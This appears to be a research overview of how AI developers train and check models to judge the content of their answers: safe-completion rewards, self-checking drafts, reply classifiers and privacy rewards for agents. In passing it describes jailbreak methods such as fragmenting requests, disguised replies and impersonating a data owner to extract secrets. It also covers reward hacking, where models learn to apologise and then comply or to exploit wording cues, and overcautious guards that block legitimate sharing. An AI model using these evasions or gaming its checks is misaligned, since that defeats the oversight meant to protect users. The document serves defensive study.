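A public chatbot usually can't check who its users are, so its decision to answer a message works as a policy towards everyone who might send it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best overall. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others could do so little harm that they are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions.

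The earlier pathogen example counted only the harm an answer could do. Adding the benefit to honest users shows where the line falls. Let *b* be the benefit of an answer to an honest user, *h* the expected damage when someone misuses it, and *p* the share of senders who would. Answering does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If an answer is worth €5 to an honest user and a misuser would do €5,000 of damage with it, the model should answer as long as fewer than about one in 1,000 people sending the request would misuse the answer.

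Wording matters in this calculation because different people send different messages. But senders can change their wording once they learn the rule. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question neutrally, and two of them would misuse the answer. Another 100 say they want to hurt someone, and 20 of them mean it. The model should answer the first group, where one in 5,000 is dangerous, and refuse the second, where one in five is. If the 20 learn to leave out the threat, 22 of the 10,020 people who ask neutrally are dangerous, or about one in 455, which is too many for the model to give the full answer.

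The model could refuse the neutral question too, but that would deny 9,998 honest users an answer. It could instead give a less detailed answer. If that answer is worth €4 to an honest user and would let a misuser do only €400 of damage, the acceptable share of misusers rises to about one in 100, and the model can give it to everyone. The argument that a response is a policy therefore supports controlling the content of the answer as well as considering the request. The decision has to depend more on what the answer would let people do as requests become easier to disguise.

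Information that people can easily find elsewhere adds less to the expected damage. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh, among other things, how much its help adds to what is freely available. OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is concerned with whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Repeating common knowledge would rarely do that. Still, a model can add something even when every fact is public. If ten websites give conflicting instructions, a reliable answer about which one works is new information.

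A British court made a similar distinction in a case recounted by the ICO. The police had refused to confirm or deny holding files about a far-right party, although former officers had already discussed its infiltration in a BBC documentary. The Upper Tribunal ruled that the police could still refuse, because official confirmation would support firmer conclusions than a television programme could.

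Published principles show what companies intend, but their models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's specification prohibited. The principles also change over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several revisions of the Model Spec, including a new style of refusal in September 2025 and changes in August 2026 to the guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises.

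The policy argument is weaker for an assistant that knows its users. If Danny writes from an account that only he controls, the agent doesn't have to treat him as a random member of the public. It can give him his own Social Security number, although almost nobody else should get it. Similarly, a company could give a verified biosafety laboratory an answer that it withholds from the public, if it trusts the verification.

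### The cost of drafting an answer first

A system needs at least a draft of an answer to judge it. Refusing on the basis of the request can save that work, but only for the requests it refuses, because the system has to write the permitted answers anyway. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 2% of them are obviously harmful, and the average answer is 500 tokens long. Drafting and discarding the 20,000 harmful answers would add 10 million tokens to the 490 million in the permitted answers, an increase of about 2%.

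Checking every answer may take more computation, and it also causes delay. Chatbots normally show an answer as they write it. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and the complete text must be checked first, the user would see nothing for the ten seconds it takes to write a 500-token answer. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait, but the user might receive the first half of some instructions before the second half shows what they are for. Comparing each answer with everything a person has already received takes even more computation. Even for databases, where queries have a precise form, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the existing methods as requiring a lot of computing time and memory.

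A model that reasons before it answers can avoid some of this work by predicting what a full answer would contain. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered. In its reasoning, GPT-5 identified the numerical specifications as the dangerous part and planned to leave them out, without having to calculate them first. Such predictions can be wrong, and they work better for general knowledge than for the contents of a mailbox the model hasn't read.

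An agent can also do harm while drafting, because it may open records it has no authority to read. It can't recall an email it has sent, so a check on its actions has to come after it writes a tool call and before the call runs.

### Combining the two

A system using a combined rule would start with what it can reliably establish about a request: which account sent it, who would receive the result, and what kinds of information the result could include. These facts may be enough to refuse without opening any data. The system would also end the exchange if the user clearly stated a harmful intent. A claim of good intent would change the decision only if the system could verify it, and tone or alarming vocabulary alone would not affect the decision.

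If the request passed, the agent would prepare its response and check its content, its level of detail and whether each recipient should have it. A response will sometimes fail this second check because of something in the data, and reporting the failure can reveal what the data contains. The agent should therefore explain the failure only to someone entitled to see the data. If Danny asks it to forward a thread to the shop, it can safely tell him that it stopped because the thread mentions his health. If the shop asks for the thread directly, the agent should give the same reply it would give if the thread contained nothing private, so it must decide what the shop may ask for before reading the thread.

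## How can a model be trained to judge the content of its answer?

Refusal training rewards a model for sorting requests correctly. To make a model judge its answers, a developer has to base the reward on those answers instead, or check them before the user sees them. OpenAI based the reward on answers when it trained GPT-5. Other developers have taught models to check a draft in their reasoning, or have built separate classifiers to check the reply.

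### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training starts from written policies. Yuan and colleagues explain that every safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and the policy for that category defines which outputs are safe. Under the new policy on wrongdoing, an answer is unsafe if it would meaningfully help someone do harm, for example by giving steps, troubleshooting a plan or disclosing sensitive data.

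The developers then have a model write example answers from prompts with the policy attached, as they did for o3. The prompts now offer three kinds of response instead of a choice between complying and refusing. The model answers in full if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives general information and leaves out operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative. In one training example, a user asks about paying only for gum and walking out with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair.

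In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer the model writes. One gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, with lower scores for worse violations. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

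The table shows how this works for four possible answers to one dual-use request, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, so here the model would learn to give the safe partial answer. Multiplying the two scores matters because averaging them would give the full but unsafe answer 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would barely favor refusing.

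A weakness of the product, though, is that it can still favor a mild violation. The borderline answer scores lower than the partial one only while its safety score is below 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. If the reward model rated its safety slightly higher, at 0.7, its product would be 0.63, above the partial answer's 0.6.

### Changing only the training

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version got refusal training and the other got safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training, and the same non-safety training data.

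The researchers tested both versions of the model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and collected four answers to each prompt. A grading model marked every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. This is what one would expect if the model had become better at recognising dangerous answers to ordinary-sounding questions.

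Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness. Some of this gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and one with useful alternatives 3. A model can gain a point or two by refusing more informatively.

On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the version with safe-completion training gave slightly more unsafe answers than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, because unsafe answers were generally less harmful with safe-completion training. A plausible explanation for the increase is that a model rewarded for being useful will sometimes say too much in reply to an openly criminal request, which can't happen if it always refuses.

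Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also gave the worst of four safety grades to a third fewer of its answers.

### GPT-5 compared with o3

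The differences between the products were larger. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

But GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its architecture, data and general ability, so these gains can't be attributed to the training method alone. In the controlled experiment, the new method made hardly any difference on malicious prompts, which suggests that much of GPT-5's 10-point gain on such prompts came from something else. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the method works better in stronger models. That could be true, but testing it would require two stronger models that differ only in their training method.

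On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two versions in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. In the most quoted comparison between the products, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages are shares of unsafe answers, not of all answers. A model that gave ten seriously harmful answers among 23 unsafe ones would have a share of 43%. If it added 45 trivial violations, the share would fall to 15%, even though it still gave ten seriously harmful answers. GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so that isn't what happened here, but the drop from 42.7% to 14.7% still can't be read as a fall in the risk per question.

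Most of these figures depend on automatic graders. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a grader's instructions without changing their meaning could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. A comparison between two models is more reliable than either model's rate, because the same grader judged both. The human reviewers' agreement also adds some support for the results.

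### Do the reward models judge the answer?

Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training as centred on the safety of the output rather than on deciding from the input whether to refuse. Both reward models still read the prompt along with the answer. They need it because a reply such as "yes, about twice as much" can't be understood without the question, and because OpenAI's policy still requires the model to refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm. Reading the prompt also exposes the reward models to every wording cue that refusal training could pick up.

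Suppose the safety reward model gives the same detailed answer a score of 0.2 after a blunt request and 0.7 after one phrased like an engineering problem. If the answer's helpfulness is 1.0, its rewards are also 0.2 and 0.7. A safe partial answer gets 0.6 in both cases. The model would then learn to give the details when the request is phrased like an engineering problem and the partial answer when it is blunt, which is close to what o3 did with its two pyrotechnics prompts.

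A tester could check for this by pairing each answer in a fixed set, some dangerous and some harmless, with several prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. None of the prompts should state a purpose, because the policy allows a stated purpose to change the score. If the safety score changes when only the prompt's wording does, the reward model has learned to use the cue. The tester could then give the same sets of prompts to the two controlled models and measure how much usable information each answer contains. If safe-completion training works as described, that amount should vary less with wording than it does after refusal training.

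The published results don't include this test. The 9,000 prompts are separate user questions, not rewordings of each other. For the pyrotechnics pair, Yuan and colleagues print only GPT-5's answer to the engineering version. In that answer, GPT-5 offered a circuit model in symbols instead of the figures, and the user could fill it in from the manufacturer's data.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) comes closer with a benchmark of matched prompts that keep the task roughly the same while the user's intent changes from benign to dual-use to malicious. But it tests whether models adjust their help to the intent, so a difference between answers can count in a model's favour. Testing the effect of wording would require prompts with the same intent as well as the same task.

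Asking a grader for separate verdicts is another way to find out what it responds to. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a model reads a conversation and returns one label for harmful intent and another for harmful content. The final label is positive if either of them is. A reward model trained only on the final label would be unable to learn which of the two made it positive.

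Hiding the prompt from the grader wouldn't solve the problem either, because answers also contain superficial cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested seven classifiers that read replies. When a harmful reply began with a stock refusal, all seven sometimes changed their verdict from harmful to harmless. The training data may explain this. In one training set, no reply to a harmful prompt was both a refusal and harmful. Another had 114 such replies, or 0.58% of its refusals. A classifier trained on this data can do very well by treating any apology as safe. A safety reward model that did the same would reward a model for apologising and then complying.

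### Drafting an answer and checking it

In safe-completion training, the scores come from outside the model and only during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, instead train the model to check each answer itself before replying, a method they call Answer-Then-Check. The model begins its reasoning by summarizing the answer it would give in one to five sentences. It then checks the summary against safety policies before writing the reply the user sees. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a request's purpose, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful content.

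This training requires examples of harmful summaries. Most models refuse to write these, so the team had an "uncensored" model write harmful answers and another model summarise them. The full set has 80,426 examples, including about 29,000 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. These keep the model from learning to treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The safety figures average over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. For comparison, one column shows the original model with Llama Guard, a separate classifier, filtering its finished answers.

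| | Original | Original with filter | Trained on examples | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, judged by Llama Guard | 50.1% | 78.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Safe responses, judged by the HarmBench classifier | 65.3% | 87.1% | 95.8% | 99.6% |
| Harmless requests answered | 93.3% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Maths, coding and general knowledge | 61.9% | 61.6% | 59.8% | 57.6% |

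Llama Guard also selected the training examples and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so its verdicts are biased in the method's favor. The HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training, gives the same ranking. The model became safer while refusing fewer harmless requests, so it had not simply become more likely to refuse every kind of request. Its general ability scores fell by two to four points.

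Cao and colleagues compared Answer-Then-Check with their own version of Deliberative Alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3, in which a model reasons about the policy without writing an answer first. Against two kinds of jailbreak, the Deliberative Alignment model responded safely 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model trained on Answer-Then-Check examples. If the two models are otherwise comparable, most of the improvement comes from reasoning about safety, and drafting an answer first adds about three percentage points.

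The version trained by reinforcement learning is the safest, but it is also the least clear example of a model judging its answer. Its reward depends on the safety of both the summary and the final reply, and the summaries do become safe. A model that no longer drafts anything harmful must be choosing what to leave out before or during drafting, when it has little information besides the request. The check after drafting then has less harmful content to find.

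Drafting and checking an answer increased the time Qwen2.5 7B took on a set of maths problems from 58 to 77 seconds. Cao and colleagues cut this to 62 seconds by adding 1,000 ordinary examples that taught the model to skip the check for normal questions. They report that safety stayed about the same, but the model now has to decide from the request whether its answer needs checking. On harmful requests, both versions were much faster than the original model, because a refusal is shorter than the answers the original gave once jailbroken.

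Another weakness of the method is that the model checks only a summary, then writes the detailed reply after the summary has passed. A summary such as "explains how the device works" could describe an encyclopaedia paragraph or a full set of specifications. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a grader that reads a model's reasoning and final answer together and takes points off if the answer contains conclusions the reasoning doesn't support. The grader wouldn't catch a reply that agrees with a vague or mistaken check.

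### Classifiers that read the reply

A separate classifier avoids this gap, because it reads the text that the user would receive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented Anthropic's first system of this kind. One classifier read only the request, and another read only the reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

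A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways around both classifiers. They could split a harmful request and scatter it through harmless text, which got it past the first classifier. They could also have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to a reader who hadn't seen the request. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The team expected attackers to find disguises that reduced the model's performance less.

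Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then follows the reply as the model writes it. Later versions needed less compute. In the table, compute is relative to the system with separate classifiers, and a high-risk jailbreak is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons.

| System | Cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts |
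|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the request and reply together roughly halved refusals but made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run, because a larger model had to read every reply. The 2025 paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the effect of this change. All these rates include exchanges that were rightly blocked.

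The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

The final system reduces computation by starting with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the model's activations while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces these activations. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

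The probe was hard to train because it has to score every token, while each training label applied to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the opening as harmless and give a high score only when the instructions began.

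An exchange classifier scores the request before the reply begins, so it doesn't judge the answer's content alone and can block a question whose answer would have been harmless. The team also found that a classifier trained to read requests worked well on whole exchanges, and used it without training it specifically for that task. It may well have kept any wording cues it had learned. The drop in refusals is somewhat reassuring, but a test that rewords the requests and keeps the replies fixed would be as informative here as for OpenAI's reward models.

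A classifier is also limited to blocking, whereas a model can write a better response when a refusal would be wrong. Cao and colleagues included 524 examples of supportive replies to messages about self-harm in their training data. Two judge models preferred the resulting answers from Llama 3.1 8B to flat refusals about 95% of the time.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept the approach after GPT-5. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, describes that model's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. The main safety tests in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) measure whether a model's output breaks policy, not whether the model refused. The GPT-5.6 models did about as well as earlier ones on these tests, except on gore.

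Those tests use conversations that earlier models handled badly, so they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while unacceptable responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

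In addition to training, OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, much like Anthropic's probe. In the later full report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

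By September 2026, OpenAI was also using "safe completion" as the name of a measure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break policy. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation. As with GPT-5 and o3, the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the training method contributed.

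Astra also takes more account of the person asking. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Other tests use conversations about violence or self-harm in which the model has to infer the danger from the whole conversation, because no single message reveals it. In some of these, Astra also receives safety signals from the user's other conversations.

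Including actions matters most for agents, because a model can decline in its reply and still make the harmful tool call. OpenAI tested Astra in agentic settings, including chats connected to outside services, and found it better than Sol at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's examples are requests for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, and none is an ordinary request that leads to a leak.

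## How can an agent be trained to share only what a task needs?

Safe-completion training penalises answers that would help someone do harm. But most of what a mail assistant reads is harmless, and its job is to pass some of it on. Its reward should rise when a message includes what the recipient needs and fall when it includes anything the recipient shouldn't have.

### A reward for what the message contains

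Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models with such a reward in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. Lan (2026) describes the method in detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*. The team had GPT-4 write 729 tasks in which an assistant sends an email or chat message for a user. Each task started from a setting, such as healthcare or finance, and a condition for sharing (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 invented a sender, a recipient and a set of personal details, marked each detail as required or restricted, and chose keywords that software could use to find it in a message. The model being trained sees the details mixed together and unmarked.

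Before it writes the message, the model has to reason about each detail and decide whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Software then searches the message, but not the reasoning, for the keywords:

reward = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

A response in the wrong format scores −1. The model writes several responses to each task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

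Suppose an agent is booking a physiotherapy appointment. The clinic needs the user's name, telephone number, injury and free afternoons. The agent can also see the user's salary, divorce papers and burglar alarm code. With one keyword per detail, a message with all four needed details and the alarm code scores 4/4 − 1/3 = 0.67. A message that leaves out both the code and the free afternoons scores 3/4 − 0 = 0.75, so the leak lowers the score slightly more than the omission does. If the agent could see ten restricted details instead of three, the leak would subtract only 0.1, and the first message would score higher. The formula also subtracts the same amount for leaking the salary as for leaking the alarm code.

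On held-out tasks of the same kind, the share of messages that included every required detail and no restricted one rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral 7B and from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. PrivacyLens is a harder test because its cases contain long records of tool use. The table shows the results from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3. "Prompt" means the instruction to reason about each detail, without any training.

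| Model | Leakage: original | Prompt | Trained | Helpfulness: original | Prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training cut leakage by about a third in three of the four models and left helpfulness roughly unchanged. The prompt alone reduced Mistral's leakage slightly more, but only by making the model much less helpful. Llama's overall leakage didn't fall. It was so unhelpful to begin with that it had few chances to leak, but among the actions the judge rated helpful, Lan reports that leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

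### Checking each flow without training

PrivacyChecker, the prompt that Wang and colleagues developed, works on a model without further training. The model first lists every flow of information that the request, the tool results and the earlier conversation imply, giving the five parameters of contextual integrity for each. It then decides whether to allow each flow, answering yes or no with a short reason, and leaves the rejected details out of its message. A company can add its own rules, such as never sharing a telephone number.

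Wang and colleagues report a reduction in leakage of over 75% across a range of models. Their results on PrivacyLens support that figure only for DeepSeek-R1, whose leak rate fell from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, a reduction of just under 75%, but the reduction was only 57% for o1 and 39% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning. Helpfulness fell in every model, by at most a quarter of a point.

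PrivacyChecker works better when the model writes down its judgments. When Qwen3 14B did not write them down, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%, not far below the 37.5% it had without PrivacyChecker. When the researchers supplied the correct list of information flows, the rate fell to 9.8%, so some leaks came from flows that the model had missed or misdescribed. In Microsoft's tests of OpenAI's o3 with live tools such as Gmail and Notion, PrivacyChecker reduced leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

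### Finding rules by simulated attack

In most of these cases, nobody is trying hard to get the information. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, looked for rules that would protect information from a determined attacker. In their simulations, one agent holds another person's secret and a second agent tries to get it by email or message. A language model reads the transcripts and rewrites the attacker's instructions until they work better, then does the same for the defender, and continues alternating between the two.

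Their measure, leak velocity, is 100% if every secret item leaks in the defender's first action, lower if the leak takes longer, and zero if nothing leaks. The search went through these stages:

| Attacker's method | Defender's rule | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | General advice to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| Invent consent and urgency | General advice to protect privacy | 76.0% |
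| Invent consent and urgency | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Pose as that person and confirm | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% |
| Pose as that person and confirm | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% |

The impersonator wrote from its own account. This worked in three of five attempts on GPT-5.1 in the ChatGPT Atlas browser with a live Outlook account, though Zhang and Yang think it would never work on a person.

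The final rules were developed from five scenarios but also worked in 100 new ones. In the new scenarios, the best adapted impersonation attacks reached a leak velocity of 4.9%, compared with 32.4% against the earlier consent rule. The final rules transferred less well to other models. With Qwen3 32B as the defender, they did no better than the shorter, earlier rules, and Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models can't follow such a detailed protocol.

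The search produced a check on the recipient, which a stranger can't pass by choosing better words. Under the same rules, Jarvis would have had to confirm with Danny before sending anything.

### Training a separate adviser

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, turned such attacks into training data. They compared three defences. One puts privacy rules in the agent's system prompt. Another uses a guard, a separate model that allows or blocks each outgoing message. The third, their own, adds an instructor, a small model that reads what the agent has just received and advises it on the next step, such as confirming a meeting time but declining to give an ID number. Each of their 115 scenarios includes one to three items the agent may share with the recipient and one to three it must not.

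Before any training, agents with no defence withheld 35.5% of the forbidden items. A privacy prompt raised this to 48.1%, a guard to 47.0% and an instructor to 75.9%. Guards often inferred that information must be fine to pass on because it had reached the agent without anyone blocking it. Two models with extra safety training did little better as guards or instructors than their ordinary versions. Wen and colleagues think this is because one had learned to prevent harmful content, which is a different skill from judging who may know what, and the other needs detailed rules from its user.

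To train the instructor, the team collected conversations that ended in a leak and cut each one off just before the advice that failed to prevent it. The instructor writes new advice, the agent takes one action, and the reward depends on which items that action discloses. The team trained the guard on the same kind of failures, rewarding it for correctly allowing or blocking a message. A language model improved the prompt by search. The first two columns below cover 100 new scenarios, and the last two cover a fresh round of attacks on the 15 training scenarios.

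| Defence after training or search | New scenarios: forbidden items withheld | New scenarios: needed items shared | New attacks: forbidden items withheld | New attacks: needed items shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% | 81.0% |
| Instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

In ordinary use, the improved prompt works nearly as well as the instructor and is much simpler, but the instructor does better against attacks. The prompt had withheld 89.0% of forbidden items against the attacks that search had already found, so rules that resist those attacks may still fail against ones found by a new search.

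The guard's main fault is that it blocks a message without explaining why. An agent whose message mixes permitted and forbidden items may resend it several times and then give up without sharing anything. The trained guard was also easy to get around with small changes to the request, such as asking for an event's title instead of its details. This example changes the content slightly as well as the wording, but the guard's failure suggests that it had learned what the attacks in its training data looked like.

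### Scoring what a reader could work out

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, also penalised what a message implies. They trained agents that bargain, file complaints or apply for things on someone's behalf. A second model, the opponent, has never seen the user's private record. It reads the conversation and the agent's reply and writes down whatever private facts it can infer. A judge compares these with the protected facts and scores how much of each one the opponent recovered. Leakage is the average score, with each fact weighted from 1 to 3 by severity, and

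reward = utility − 0.5 × leakage

Suppose a tenant's protected facts are their maximum rent (weight 3) and their moving date (weight 1). The agent makes good progress with the landlord, for a utility of 1, but its reply lets the landlord work out the maximum rent. Leakage is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

Training reduced leakage from 57.7% to 19.0% in Qwen3 4B and from 37.0% to 5.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, while utility rose by 7 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% without this training. When Huang and colleagues removed the opponent and checked replies directly against the list of protected facts, leakage after training was 22.6 points higher. Most of the reduction remained when a different model played the opponent. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training, so the agents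 didn't reduce leakage by lying more.

Most of the remaining leaks came from agents that volunteered a supporting fact. For example, an agent might legitimately ask a landlord for a shorter lease, but then add, unprompted, that the tenant's contract ends in June. The figures cover single replies, not whole negotiations.

### How such training goes wrong

An agent can avoid every leak by sharing nothing, so rewarding privacy alone can teach it to withhold details the task needs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their instructor only for privacy, agents withheld 97.4% of forbidden items in new scenarios but shared only 48.0% of the needed ones. Every reward described above is designed to prevent this excessive withholding, but the rewards differ in how they score leaks. The table scores four replies to a task with two needed details and two equally serious forbidden ones. The figures for Huang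 and colleagues' reward assume that sharing both needed details earns full utility and sharing nothing earns none. Wen and colleagues' reward is twice the number of needed items shared, divided by the sum of needed items shared, forbidden items shared and all needed items.

| Reply discloses | Privacy alone | Lan and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed details only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
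| Both needed, one forbidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lan and colleagues' reward scores an agent that shares everything as low as one that shares nothing. Under the other two rewards, an agent that shares everything still scores fairly well. This may partly explain why an instructor that Wen and colleagues trained on their combined reward from the start withheld only 45.0% of forbidden items. They attribute the problem to noisy rewards early in training, and they solved it by rewarding privacy alone for the first 400 of 600 steps.

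*PrivacyAlign* documents further problems with keyword-based rewards in Lan and colleagues' data. A model can avoid the penalty by paraphrasing a restricted detail, but it also loses credit for paraphrasing a required one. About a tenth of the restricted entries have four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", and can match unrelated text. The required and restricted lists overlap in 37 of the 729 tasks, including a hotel booking task that both rewards and penalises the model for writing "250 attendees".

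The lists also contain GPT-4's opinions about what people should share, and a model trained on them learns those opinions. Such opinions can be odd. In *PrivacyAlign*, GPT-5.5 recreated the labels for CIMemories and marked a past violation for improper medication records as something a job applicant needed to tell a potential employer. *PrivAct* (2026) trains models on preferences built from PrivacyLens, so it inherits that benchmark's labels. In one PrivacyLens case, a user asks an agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs, but the labels mark her available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive.

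*PrivacyAlign* uses human judgements instead. In 1,350 scenarios, annotators compared two replies, marked leaks and omissions in each and explained their choice. During training, a judge model reads these annotations before it compares new replies to the same task. Before training, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B avoided both leaks and omissions in 19.1% of test cases. Training with Lan and colleagues' reward and data raised this to 21.9%, and training with the annotations raised it to 32.6%. Training with the annotations had the advantage of using scenarios from the same source as the test. But training with the same judge and no annotations made the model worse, so the annotations clearly helped.

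People also disagree about whether a reply leaks information. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 78% of the time. Another option is to take the norms from established privacy and safety standards, as *Context Reasoner* does, but an assistant has to make many decisions that no statute covers, such as which to-do items to send a friend.

Gains also tend to shrink on unfamiliar tests. *PrivacyAlign*'s training reduced Qwen3 4B's leakage from 63.0% to 40.8% on its own test, but only from 54.0% to 51.9% on PrivacyLens. Huang and colleagues' training cut Qwen3 4B's overall rate of harmful failures from 41.7% to 12.0% on PrincipalBench, an outside test of loyalty to a user, but reduced its leak rate only from 12.0% to 10.2%.

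### Training data that separates wording from release

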